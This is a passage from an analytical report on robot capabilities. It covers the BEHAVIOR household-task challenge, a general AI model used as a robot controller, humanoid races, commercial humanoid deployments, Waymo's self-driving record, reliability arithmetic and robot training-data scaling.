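Simulated tests are less realistic, but they allow thousands of trials under the same rules. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) is a contest with 100 household tasks in seven simulated homes. The tasks range from switching on a radio to cooking a meal. Teams can train on 20,000 demonstrations, 200 for each task, in which people steered the simulated robot by remote control. A run counts as a full success if every goal condition holds at the end, for example that the food is in the fridge and the door is shut. Otherwise it earns partial credit:

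Q = (goal conditions met) / (all goal conditions)

The BEHAVIOR Challenge organisers rank teams by their average Q over all runs and tasks. They use hidden versions of the tasks for the final ranking, and the rules forbid teams from repeating a run and submitting the best result.

*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second-placed team completed 41.2% of its runs, with an average Q of 0.615. The team did 2,000 runs, covering 20 hidden versions of each task, so chance should shift the success rate by only a couple of percentage points. Teams are ranked by Q, so the winner's Q must have been at least 0.615. *Winning BEHAVIOR 1K Challenge* (Robot Learning Collective) reports that the winner a year earlier completed 12.4% of its runs, with a Q of 0.260.

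He and colleagues built on a world action model, a network that predicts the next stretch of video together with the movements that would produce it. In long chores, the same view can call for different actions. A closed fridge, for example, looks the same before and after the robot has put the food away. The team therefore gave the robot a short visual history and a separate network that estimates how far the task has progressed. This estimate helps select among versions of the model that the team tuned for picking, placing, opening or closing.

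The result is far short of the household milestone of about 80% of tasks in an unfamiliar home. The hidden tests are new versions of known tasks, and the system relies on knowing which of the 100 tasks it faces. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 champions' 2026 entry, which went further. Its model never reads an instruction and instead has a learned code for each task, so it can receive exactly 100 different orders.

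Small failure rates compound over long chores. Larchenko and colleagues divide the 100 tasks into 413 stages, or about four per task. If every stage were equally hard and failures were independent, a 41.2% success rate would imply about 81% success per stage (0.412^(1/4.13) ≈ 0.81). Finishing 80% of the tasks would require about 95% per stage. In practice, the stages depend on each other. He and colleagues cite work on the same simulator which found that a robot can complete one skill but leave things in a state from which the next skill can't start.

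Partial credit can hide this problem. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports results for individual tasks, each run ten times. Cooking a frozen pie and tidying a bathroom both had an average Q of 0.70, but the robot finished cooking the pie in seven runs and tidying the bathroom in only two. It cooked a brisket in seven runs but did not finish cleaning the patio in any run.

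The time limits are also easier than they look. A run must finish within 1.5 times the average length of the human demonstrations, which last about six minutes. But people recorded those demonstrations by steering a robot by remote control, not by doing the chore by hand. The simulator's clock also stops while the robot's computer works. The rules allow an average of one second of real time for each step, and each simulated second has about 30 steps, so a robot could be about 30 times too slow for a real kitchen and still qualify. For the longest task, the limit is almost 11 hours of computing for about 22 minutes of simulated time.

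### GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller

Some teams now use a general-purpose AI model for certain chores instead of training a robot model. Larchenko and colleagues did this with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The model worked as a coding agent that received observations from the simulated robot and called software tools to move it. It practised on the training versions of each task, and each test run started from a frozen copy of that practice session.

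On the 14 tasks where the team used it, Astra reached an average Q of 0.639, against 0.108 for the team's own robot model. That is a large gap for a system that nobody trained specifically for this robot. But the team picked these tasks because Astra had done better on them in its own trials, so the comparison is weak evidence about the other 86. The team's public submission, which included only part of Astra's results, had a Q of 0.446 and completed 27.3% of runs. The robot model alone had a Q of 0.392.

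A broader test avoids this selection. He and colleagues cite a team from SenseNova that gave Astra notes prepared from the demonstrations and let it try all 100 tasks once each. Astra completed 37%. With only one run per task, the margin of error is around nine or ten percentage points either way, so Astra may have been about as good as the second-placed robot model or clearly worse. It was also extremely slow and expensive, averaging over 400 minutes and 70 million tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) per task, including preparation, for chores that a remote operator finishes in about six minutes.

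Both results come from the simulator. They are good evidence that a general AI model can plan a chore, notice mistakes and write its own control programs, but they don't show that it can handle real objects at a useful speed. If the cost falls quickly, as it often has for language models, this approach could supply the planning that π0.7 lacked in the air fryer test.

Other teams have tried similar methods on smaller sets of tasks. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes AI agents that practised six difficult BEHAVIOR tasks for 128 episodes each and wrote programs to control the robot. Their Q averaged 0.465 and ranged from 0.09 on one task to a perfect 1.00 on another. The system in *RoboHarness* (2026) averaged 0.445 on ten tasks with five runs each, but a person had written a procedure for each task into the instructions, so the AI didn't have to find the plan alone.

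| System | Tasks | Runs | Full success | Average Q | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective, 2025 winner | 50 | 500 | 12.4% | 0.260 | Organisers |
| He and colleagues, 2026 second place | 100 | 2,000 | 41.2% | 0.615 | Organisers |
| *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, tasks of 2025 | 50 | 500 | 41.4% | 0.619 | The team |
| Astra with prepared notes, in He and colleagues | 100 | 100 | 37% | not given | The team |
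| *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* | 6 | 60 | not given | 0.465 | The team |
| *RoboHarness* | 10 | 50 | not given | 0.445 | The team |

The rows where the organisers ran the test deserve the most weight, but self-reported scores aren't necessarily inflated. For example, He and colleagues measured their own success rate at 40.9%, and the organisers later measured it at 41.2%.

### Races and games against people

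In April 2025, the fastest robot in Beijing's first humanoid half-marathon finished in 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. A year later, a robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). It averaged about 25 km/h over 21 kilometres. The winner and the next two finishers, also from Honor, were all faster than the human record of 57 minutes and 20 seconds.

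The winner steered itself, but it hit a barricade and fell in the final sprint, and staff had to make adjustments before it could finish, according to China Daily's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half marathon* (2026). A remote-controlled Honor robot finished sooner, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but the scoring rules favoured autonomy. Only about 40% of the robots ran autonomously.

In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich and Intel reported that their autonomous drone, Swift, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Swift used an onboard camera and computer, and had learned the course in simulation. The researchers noted that human pilots coped better with changes in lighting and could keep racing after a crash, which Swift had not learned to do.

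Table tennis is harder because the opponent keeps changing what the robot has to do. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its robot arm won 13 of 29 matches against people it had never played. It beat all the beginners and just over half of the intermediate players, but lost to every advanced player. That result is two years old, so it is a poor guide to how well the best table-tennis robots play now.

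### Why a robot can outrun a champion before it can fold a strange shirt

Running fast and folding laundry are very different problems for a robot. A simulator can describe a running robot with a few dozen numbers, such as the angle and speed of each joint. The road is hard and mostly flat, and each stride closely resembles the last. Developers can therefore train a control program in simulation for the equivalent of many years, then use it on the real robot.

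A crumpled shirt can take so many shapes that describing its shape requires hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the robot can't see most of the folds. The cloth also slides and stretches where the fingers touch it, which is hard to simulate accurately. Practice with real shirts is slow, and somebody has to reset the shirt after each attempt.

Errors are also easier to recover from in running than in handling clothes. A running robot that lands slightly off balance can correct itself and return to a familiar position within a stride or two. A robot that grips a sleeve instead of a collar changes the arrangement of the cloth, possibly to an unfamiliar one, which can lead to the compounding errors that Amin and colleagues described.

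Engineers can also build the body around a single race. Honor gave its robot legs about 95 centimetres long, modelled on those of outstanding athletes, and a liquid-cooling system so that it could run hard for most of an hour. Its motors also don't tire as muscles do. The Honor engineer Du Xiaodi said the sturdier structure and the cooling might be useful in industry later. Neither would help much with handling a shirt, though, and a household robot has to work its fingers into a collar, carry a full pan and open a stiff jar with the same pair of hands.

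Contest rules can also allow a robot runner to win after falling once and getting help, but the same fall in a warehouse would stop work and might injure someone. Superhuman speed over a half-marathon is therefore a narrow achievement and weak evidence about when robots will reach the later milestones.

### Whether the results form a trend

METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tracks progress in software with a "time horizon", the length of task that an AI completes half the time. It records how long skilled people take over each task and then fits a curve of roughly this form:

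P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the probability of success is one half. Estimating h for successive models gives a trend.

In July 2025 METR extended the method to other fields, including driving, where it used Tesla owners' reports of how far the driver-assistance software went between interventions. The horizon for driving grew much more slowly than the horizons for software tasks. Driving suits this measure because it is nearly continuous and failures are easy to count.

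The time-horizon method suits household chores less well. It assumes that difficulty rises fairly smoothly with the time people need, but in physical work the difficult part can last two seconds, and a short task such as threading a needle can be harder than a longer one such as sweeping a floor. Demonstrations in the BEHAVIOR Challenge average 352 seconds and the second-placed system completed 41% of its runs, but these figures don't establish that robots have a time horizon of just under six minutes. The BEHAVIOR times also come from remote operators, who are slow at different things from people using their hands. A proper fit would need success rates for tasks of many lengths, with human times for doing them by hand.

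The contest has only two annual results, and they support very different trends. The second-placed team's Q rose from 0.251 in 2025 to 0.615 in 2026. If Q kept rising by the same amount each year, it would reach 0.8 in about six months. Larchenko and colleagues report that their robot model improved from 0.260 to 0.371 on the 50 tasks that both contests share. At that rate, it would take almost four more years to reach 0.8. Neither calculation is much of a basis for a forecast, because the first includes a switch to a new kind of model and the second mostly reflects longer training of an old one.

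Between the two years, the organisers also doubled the number of tasks from 50 to 100 and cut the time limit from 2 to 1.5 times the human average. The shorter limit made the contest harder, but the new tasks may have made it a little easier. The model that scored a Q of 0.371 on the old 50 tasks scored 0.392 on all 100, which implies about 0.413 on the new ones. It is therefore more useful to compare results on the old tasks alone. Full success on those rose from 12.4% for the 2025 winner to 41.4% for the system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, although the second figure is self-reported and comes from the public versions of the tasks. Progress was fast by any of these measures.

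Real-robot leaderboards have a different limitation. RoboArena, as He and colleagues explain, ranks robot models by pairwise comparisons at many sites, and the evaluators don't know which model they are watching. A common way to turn such votes into scores is to give each model a number s so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

The predictions depend only on the difference between two models' scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the predictions. The scores can therefore show which model is better, but not whether either is good. Entering a human remote operator as a competitor would give the models a fixed point of comparison.

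Half-marathon times are a clear measure, but their recent trend can't continue. The winning time fell by a factor of 3.2 between 2025 and 2026. Another improvement of that size would require a humanoid to run at about 80 km/h next April. Early gains in a contest often come from fixing obvious faults, and progress slows once the machines approach the limits of their motors and batteries.

Company demonstrations are the least suitable data for measuring a trend, because viewers usually see the best attempt and don't know how many others there were. Hidden remote control can distort the trend much more. If a company secretly steered its robot by remote control in 2025 and showed an equally fluent autonomous robot in 2026, the two videos would look the same even though the robot had gone from no independent skill to a great deal. To measure progress, researchers would need to repeat the same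 tasks each year, use new homes and objects for every test, and record every attempt and every time a person helped.

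## Robots in paid work and the record of self-driving cars

Customers who use a robot for months learn things that contests don't measure, such as how often it stops and how much staff time it takes up. Manufacturers shipped tens of thousands of humanoids in 2026, but most buyers wanted to study them, train them or watch them perform. The few companies that use humanoids for ordinary work publish little about hours, output or failures. Self-driving cars have a much longer record, and part of the disagreement about robots is over whether robots will take as long as the cars have.

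### Who bought the humanoids of 2026

Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. More than 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, 19% to service jobs such as guiding visitors, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 humanoids in six months. By comparison, factories installed about 542,000 conventional industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

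The research firm Smart Analytics Global estimates that companies shipped 19,100 humanoids in the same six months, more than 70% of them for industrial and commercial use, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint's figures for service, manufacturing and logistics add up to only 37%. The two firms probably define their categories differently. For example, a business that rents out dancing robots is a commercial customer, but its robots are used for entertainment. Counterpoint Research notes that one of the best-selling product lines is popular with such businesses.

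Even the totals are uncertain. Baptista and colleagues reported a Chinese industry count of more than 40,000 humanoids in the same half-year, about twice either estimate. Some of the gap may come from what each organisation counts as a humanoid, since many newer models have wheels and others are child-sized.

Governments also account for some of the demand. Chinese state bodies spent at least $230 million on robots, training systems and demonstration projects in the first half of 2026, according to *Почему человекоподобные роботы плохо продаются*, an opinion article by Южаков, the founder of the Russian robot maker Promobot.

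In June, Morgan Stanley doubled its forecast for humanoid shipments in China in 2026 to 50,000, its second increase of the year, according to Popa (2026) in *China humanoid robot forecast doubles to 50,000*. But in November it published a survey of 94 Chinese executives in manufacturing, industry and services, which the Chinese financial news agency 财联社 reported in *摩根士丹利发布最新人形机器人调查* (2026). They expected to adopt humanoids about a year later than respondents had expected in 2025. Only 18% of potential adopters were satisfied with current models' performance, down five percentage points, though 64% still thought they might adopt humanoids within three years.

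The executives' financial requirements give a rough idea of how productive a robot has to be. According to 财联社, 72% said that a humanoid makes economic sense only below 100,000 yuan, and on average they wanted their money back within 26 months. To pay back 100,000 yuan in that time, a robot has to save about 3,850 yuan a month after power, repairs and supervision. If a worker costs 7,000 yuan a month, the robot must produce at least 55% of one worker's output, plus enough to cover its running costs.

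A slow robot could reach that level by working longer hours. Южаков writes that robots at a training centre in the Chinese city of Liuzhou did simple operations at about 20% of human speed. Working three shifts a day, a robot at that speed would do 60% of what a person does in one shift, which would barely cover its cost even if nobody had to supervise or repair it.

### What humanoids do at work

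Digit, a two-legged robot from the American company Agility Robotics, has one of the longest records in commercial service. It started work in June 2024 at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO, where it lifts plastic crates from wheeled carts and puts them on a conveyor. Agility announced in November 2025 that Digit had moved more than 100,000 crates there. That is about 280 per working day, which a person moving one crate a minute would finish in under five hours. The total is evidence that Digit can do this job for over a year, but not that it works as fast as a person.

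Figure's robots at a BMW factory in South Carolina have a more detailed record, though it comes from Figure. In November 2025 the company reported that over eleven months its Figure 02 robots had run for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts into a fixture for welding. Its target was to load three parts every 84 seconds. The reported totals work out to about 150 seconds for every three parts, though the robots may have spent some of that time waiting for the production line. The hours amount to only about 125 ten-hour shifts, or one shift on roughly half the weekdays in the period.

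Figure set a target of placing more than 99% of the parts correctly and needing no human intervention during a shift. At the average pace above, a robot would load about 240 sets of parts in a ten-hour shift, so failing on 1% of sets would still mean two or three failures. Figure also said the robot's forearm broke most often.

UBTECH, a Chinese manufacturer, has placed its Walker robots in several car factories and in plants belonging to the electronics maker Foxconn. MERICS reports that the newest model can swap its own battery, which lets it work almost continuously. MERICS also reports that the company aims to raise the robots' productivity to 80% of a human's, so they presumably fall short of that now.

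Atlas, which Boston Dynamics makes for customers including its owner, Hyundai, is at an earlier stage. Hyundai said in January 2026 that Atlas would start by sorting parts at its factory in Georgia in 2028 and move on to assembly by 2030. The Romanian news agency Mediafax, summarising an AFP report from a robotics summit in Boston, said Atlas was still in testing at Hyundai, as was another humanoid, AEON, at a BMW factory. Chris Matthieu of the camera maker RealSense said at the summit that most humanoids people see are either remotely controlled or limited to very specific routes and tasks.

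People do much of the work of household robots by remote control. When 1X launched its household robot, NEO, in October 2025, a person standing to one side was controlling it, according to Mediafax. In a *Wall Street Journal* test at the time, a remote operator took about five minutes to load three items into a dishwasher with NEO. 1X told buyers that its staff could take over for chores the robot hadn't learned.

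Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that Tau Robotics charges $60 an hour to clean homes in San Francisco with a humanoid robot. Asimov, a rival that collects training data, sends a human cleaner wearing sensors for as little as $10 an hour after a free first visit. The value of the data covers part of the cost of both services, so neither price shows what the cleaning alone is worth. A woman who tried a helper robot told Fortune (2026) that watching it sort shoes was "amazing", but that it wasn't very efficient and was a bit too big for a small house.

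None of these deployments comes close to the milestone of doing most manual jobs at human speed and reliability. Robots at work mostly repeat one or two tasks in a prepared place. Better evidence may come in 2027, when Morgan Stanley expects small-scale commercial use in selected tasks, according to Mint's *Chinas humanoid robot investment set to accelerate*. The bank recommends watching repeat orders, productive hours and efficiency compared with human labour. Repeat orders are especially informative because a company may buy a few robots out of curiosity but has little reason to buy many more if the first ones disappoint.

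### Self-driving cars, from the desert to the city

The modern history of self-driving cars usually starts with three races that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held between 2004 and 2007. In the first, no vehicle got further than about 7 miles along a 142-mile desert course. Five vehicles finished the second race, a year later. In the third, in 2007, six completed a course through a mock town while obeying traffic rules.

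| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2004 | Best vehicle covers about 7 of 142 miles in the desert |
| October 2005 | Five vehicles finish a 132-mile desert course; Stanford's wins |
| November 2007 | Six finish a 60-mile urban course; Carnegie Mellon's wins |
| 2009 | Google starts the project that later becomes Waymo |
| 2017 | Waymo tests cars near Phoenix with nobody at the wheel |
| October 2020 | Waymo opens a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area |
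| May 2024 | Waymo provides 50,000 paid rides a week |
| February 2026 | 400,000 a week in six metropolitan areas |
| Early 2026 | 500,000 a week in about ten cities |
| October 2026 | Waymo operates in 15 US cities |

The early progress encouraged optimistic promises. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel in ride-hailing service by 2021, and the same year Lyft's president predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. None of these predictions came true on time. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024, a little over a year after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian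 in San Francisco.

Waymo grew quickly once its technology worked. Its weekly rides rose tenfold in less than two years (Oh, *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*), which means they doubled every six or seven months. Waymo (2026) reports 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. The company aims for one million a week in 2026 (Claims Journal, *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026*, 2026).

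Opening a new city also takes less time than it used to. Waymo began giving rides to people on its waiting lists in Dallas and Houston in February 2026 and opened both services to everyone in August. The company still goes through stages in each city, first with specialists on board, then with employees as passengers, and then with the public. When it opened the Dallas service, Waymo had not started fully driverless tests on freeways there.

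Waymo is still small next to the industry it hopes to replace. Uber handled about 3.5 billion rides and deliveries worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, or about 270 million a week, more than 500 times Waymo's figure for early 2026. It is also far from clear that Waymo is profitable. Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, up from a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). That is a loss of $5.50 for every dollar of revenue (Hong, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, 2026). The division includes other businesses, so Waymo's loss per ride isn't public.

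Waymo's safety figures are the best evidence that a learned system can outperform people at a physical job in public. Waymo calculates that, across 270 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, its cars were in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. Those figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 such crashes, or one per 1.5 million miles, while human drivers would have had 1,026, or one per 260,000 miles. For crashes causing serious injury, the reduction was 95%.

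These are the company's own calculations, though it publishes the data and the method. They cover five metropolitan areas that it chose and prepared for, so they don't apply to a snowy mountain road. They also cover too few miles for a reliable comparison of deaths. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so only three or four would be expected over that distance.

### The arithmetic of reliability

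Getting from the mock town to the first public driverless service took thirteen years, partly because driving requires so many correct decisions in a row. Small failure rates compound in driving as they do in household chores. If a robot has a success rate of p per step and the steps are independent, its chance of finishing n steps without an error is pⁿ. A robot that succeeds at 99% of steps therefore finishes a 100-step job about 37% of the time, while one that succeeds at 99.9% finishes it about 90% of the time. The two look almost the same in a short demonstration, because even the less reliable robot averages only one mistake per hundred steps.

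Errors matter less if a person can step in. Suppose the 100 steps take ten minutes, a remote worker needs two minutes to fix each error, and the robot then carries on. The number of robots that one worker can look after is at most

K = (10 + 2e) / 2e

where e is the average number of errors per job.

| Success per step | 100 steps with no error | Errors per job | Robots per remote worker |
|---|---|---|---|
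| 90% | 0.003% | 10 | 1.5 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 | 6 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 | 51 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.01 | 501 |

At a wage of $20 an hour, supervision costs over $13 per robot-hour in the first row, $3.33 in the second and 39 cents in the third. Most of the saving comes from the first tenfold improvement, so a robot can be worth using well before it is reliable enough to work unsupervised. Hindustan Times reports that some delivery companies already pay people in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of partly autonomous vehicles.

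The table assumes that errors are independent and spread evenly over time, but in real fleets many errors can occur at once because every machine runs the same software. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Many Waymo cars sent requests for remote staff to confirm what to do, the requests piled up, and cars stood still in the street. A company that assigns 51 robots to each worker based on average error rates will have the same problem the first time something unusual affects them all at once.

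Robots in paid work also need to be durable. Hindustan Times notes that making a robot that can do a task once is much easier than making one that can do it hundreds of times a day for years. The robot maker Reflex wants the wires in its machines to survive 20 million bends. A joint that bends every five seconds around the clock would reach that number in a little over three years.

### Whether robots will take as long as cars

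Brooks uses self-driving cars to argue that decades pass between a demonstration and use at scale. He cites a van, equipped by the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns, that drove itself along a motorway near Munich in 1987. More than thirty years passed before driverless taxis became an ordinary service in a few cities.

How discouraging this precedent is depends on which stage robots have reached. If a robot tidying an unfamiliar kitchen in 2026 corresponds to the van of 1987, widespread use would come in the 2060s. If it corresponds to the 2007 race, the first public service would come around 2039. If it corresponds to Waymo's driverless tests of 2017, that first service would come in 2029. The 2007 race seems the closest match, because robots can now get through many chores in places they haven't seen, but nobody leaves them to do so unsupervised for months. The match is loose, though, and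 the analogy can't show which stage is right.

Levine rejected the comparison in his 2025 conversation with Patel. He said that perception has improved a great deal since 2009, and that models trained on text and images now supply some of the common sense that early self-driving cars lacked. He also argued that a robot's mistakes can be easier to correct. A car that misjudges a junction may kill someone, so developers have to make it extremely reliable before they can take the driver out. A robot that folds a shirt badly can shake it out and start again, so it can start useful work earlier and learn from each mistake it corrects.

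The reliability formula shows how much this could matter. If the robot notices and repairs a share r of its own errors, its effective success rate per step becomes

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

A robot with p = 99% that repairs nine errors in ten has an effective rate of 99.9%, and its chance of finishing the 100-step job rises from 37% to 90%. But some errors, such as a smashed glass, can't be repaired, and the robot has to notice an error before it can repair it. In the simulated chores described earlier, robots sometimes left a mess from which they couldn't continue.

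Tesla's experience counts against the second half of Levine's argument. Its customers have used driver-assistance software for years, correcting it from the driver's seat, so Tesla could deploy early and learn from mistakes on a huge scale. Tesla still missed Musk's 2020 target by years, and when it opened a small paid service in Austin in June 2025, an employee rode in each car. Early deployment brings in data, but the rare and dangerous cases can still take a long time to solve.

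Driving is also the easier problem in some ways. A car mainly has to control its steering and speed and avoid touching anything, and roads have standard markings and rules. Car makers had already spent a century making vehicles reliable and cheap. A household robot has to touch nearly everything, with hands that are still under development. So robots may make more errors than cars, as Brooks argues, even if they can tolerate more, as Levine argues.

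How rare errors must be depends on the task. Let s be the money a robot saves on each job, h the loss from an error it can't repair, and q the probability of such an error on each job. The robot is worth using only if q is less than s/h. The table assumes a saving of $2 a job, and the losses are rough guesses for illustration.

| Task | Typical error | Assumed loss | Highest tolerable error rate | Whose argument fits |
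|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | A bad fold | $0.50 | Any | Levine's |
| Putting away crockery | A broken plate | $10 | 1 in 5 | Levine's |
| Loading parts on a car line | The line stops | $2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Between the two |
| Lifting a frail person | A broken hip | $100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | Brooks's |
| Driving a passenger | A serious injury | $1 million | 1 in 500,000 | Brooks's |

Sorting parcels, picking up toys and wiping tables belong near the top of the table, while roofing, electrical work and cooking with hot oil around children belong near the bottom. Even a low-risk chore like carrying laundry can become dangerous if a heavy robot falls on someone, so the tolerable error rate depends on the machine and the people nearby as well as the chore.

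The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner from the company Brooks co-founded, is a good example for Levine's side. It went on sale in 2002 and passed a million sales in about two years. It bumped into furniture and missed patches of floor, but these mistakes did almost no harm and it could try again the next day. A robot that does several chores where mistakes matter little might spread through homes in a similar way, long before anyone trusts it to bathe a grandparent. Tolerance for mistakes is less likely to help robots reach the milestone of doing most manual jobs, because in too much of that work a single mistake can injure someone or stop a factory.

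## Whether robots can get enough training data

A robot that can start work while it still makes mistakes can record what it does, and many roboticists think such recordings are what robots lack most. Developers of language models could use text from the internet, but nobody had a reason to record how a robot's joints move as it empties a dishwasher, so robot developers have to produce that data themselves. The most common quantitative argument that human-level robots are still far off is based on this shortage of data.

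### The 100,000-year estimate

The best-known estimate of the gap between robot and language-model training data comes from the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, an editorial in Science Robotics, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported by then held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had collected in just under a year. At that pace, matching the language models' data would take about 100,000 years.

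The 100,000-year figure is in years of nonstop reading. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, would read about 130 million words a year, or 13 trillion in 100,000 years. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, so text alone nearly accounts for the total. Goldberg attributes all 100,000 years to text in an interview with UC Berkeley News, which appears in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025).

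The calculation treats an hour of robot data as worth an hour of reading, but nobody knows the true ratio. Goldberg thinks robots will need more than 100,000 years of data because physical work is more complex than language. Movement data is also repetitive, since a gripper approaching a cup looks much the same from one frame to the next. But a vision-language-action model starts from a network that has already learned from text and images, so it doesn't have to learn what a cup is from robot data. If an hour of robot data is worth v hours of reading, the target becomes 100,000/v years, which is 1,000 years if v is 100 and a million if v is 0.1.

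Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence prefers to compare robot data with the datasets for models that handle several kinds of input, such as images and text. Wing's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics* quotes him as putting that gap at "between one and two orders of magnitude", or 10 to 100 times. Physical Intelligence reported using 10,000 hours of data for its first general model. If it had that amount when Levine made the estimate, the target would be at most a million hours, or 114 years. The company probably had more by then, so the target would be higher, but still far below Goldberg's.

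Goldberg's 100,000 years is also a total that many robots can share. If N robots record for a fraction f of each day, the time needed is

years = 100,000 / (N × f)

With f = 0.5, 10,000 robots would need 20 years to collect 100,000 years of data, and one million would need about ten weeks. Counterpoint Research counted roughly 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, which would need nine years if they all did nothing else. Paying people $20 an hour to steer robots for 100,000 years, or 877 million hours, would cost about $17.5 billion, excluding the robots themselves. That is nearly six times what investors put into humanoids in 2025, but it is not an impossible sum.

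This formula assumes that every hour adds something new. A million robots sorting the same parcels would soon learn little more. If only one hour in ten adds something new, a million robots would need two years instead of ten weeks.

The blog post *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* makes a similar calculation with a smaller target of 2 trillion tokens, the amount of text used to train Meta's Llama 2. At ten useful tokens a second, one robot would need about 6,300 years, which the post raises to 70,000 because no robot collects useful data every second. It then divides by 1,000 robots, by 10 for simulation and by 10 again for video of people, and arrives at 0.7 years. The last two divisions are a mistake, because adding ten years of simulation and ten years of video to each robot-year makes 21 years of data, not 100. The answer should be about 3.3 years, and that still assumes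 that simulated and filmed hours are worth as much as robot hours.

### Useful robots need data, and the data needs useful robots

The cheapest way to run a million robots is to have customers pay for their work. But customers won't pay until the robots are useful, and the robots need the training data from that work to become useful. Existing industrial robots don't solve this problem because most repeat a few movements and their owners save little of the data.

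Goldberg proposes starting with a narrow job that robots can almost do already, and using conventional engineering wherever learning is still unreliable. He has a stake in this approach because he co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose parcel-sorting machines work this way. The machines drop a parcel a few times an hour, and a person helps. Over four years they sorted more than 100 million parcels and collected 22 years of data, which the company used to develop a machine that stacks parcels. Waymo similarly improves its cars with data they collect on the road. It is much less clear that a company can move from parcels to laundry this way. At 5.5 years of data per year, Ambi alone would need about 18,000 years to reach Goldberg's total.

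The loop can start before robots pay for themselves if someone will pay for the recordings. A company can afford to run a robot when

w + d > c

where w is the value of an hour's work, d is the value of an hour's data and c is the hourly cost. A robot that costs $10 an hour and does $4 worth of work needs a buyer who values the data at more than $6. The cheap home-cleaning services in San Francisco already run partly on this basis. But d will fall as companies accumulate ordinary recordings, so w has to rise before investors lose patience.

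### How performance grows with data

How much the gap matters depends on how fast robots improve as their data grows. Researchers describe this with scaling laws, formulas that they fit to results from datasets of different sizes. The usual form is a power law:

error = β × X^(−α)

Here X is the amount of data, β sets the starting level and α sets how fast the error falls. If α is 0.5, halving the error takes four times as much data.

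Researchers at Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes did an early study of this kind, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and tested robots more than 15,000 times, mainly on pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad. The gap between the robots' scores and a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law in the number of places and objects in the training data. Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 32 places, each with its own object, performance levelled off at about 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per place.

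That was enough for about 90% success in new places with new objects. Four people collected the data for two further tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers, in one afternoon. But each robot learned only one task, and folding a towel meant a single fold from left to right. The law also implies that near-perfect scores require data from many more places. For the mouse task, the researchers predicted that a score of 0.99 would require 1,191 places, compared with 32 for about 0.93.

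Later experiments used thousands of hours of data and many tasks. The phone maker Xiaomi trained a model on recordings from hand-held grippers and tested it in unfamiliar places (*Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, 2026). *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used video of people, and *UniWAM* (2026) tested robot data with and without such video.

| Experiment | Data | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | Hand-held grippers | 0 to 20,000 | Success rose from 26% to 75% |
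| Zheng and colleagues | Video of people | 1,000 to 20,000 | Average completion rose from 0.30 to 0.71 |
| *UniWAM* | Robots, with human video as an option | 250 to 5,000 | Average completion rose from 0.35 to 0.67 |

Each doubling added roughly six to ten percentage points, once Xiaomi's model had its first 2,500 hours, and none of the three experiments reached a plateau. Xiaomi's figures also allow a rough extrapolation. Its model succeeded 53% of the time with 2,500 hours, about 69% with 10,000 and 75% with 20,000. A power law that fits all three is

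failure rate = 0.25 × (20,000 / D)^0.3

where D is the number of hours. If the law continued to hold, further improvement would require the following:

| Success in unfamiliar places | Hours of data | Years of recording |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (measured) | 20,000 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 420,000 | 48 |
| 95% | 4.3 million | 490 |
| 99% | 910 million | 104,000 |

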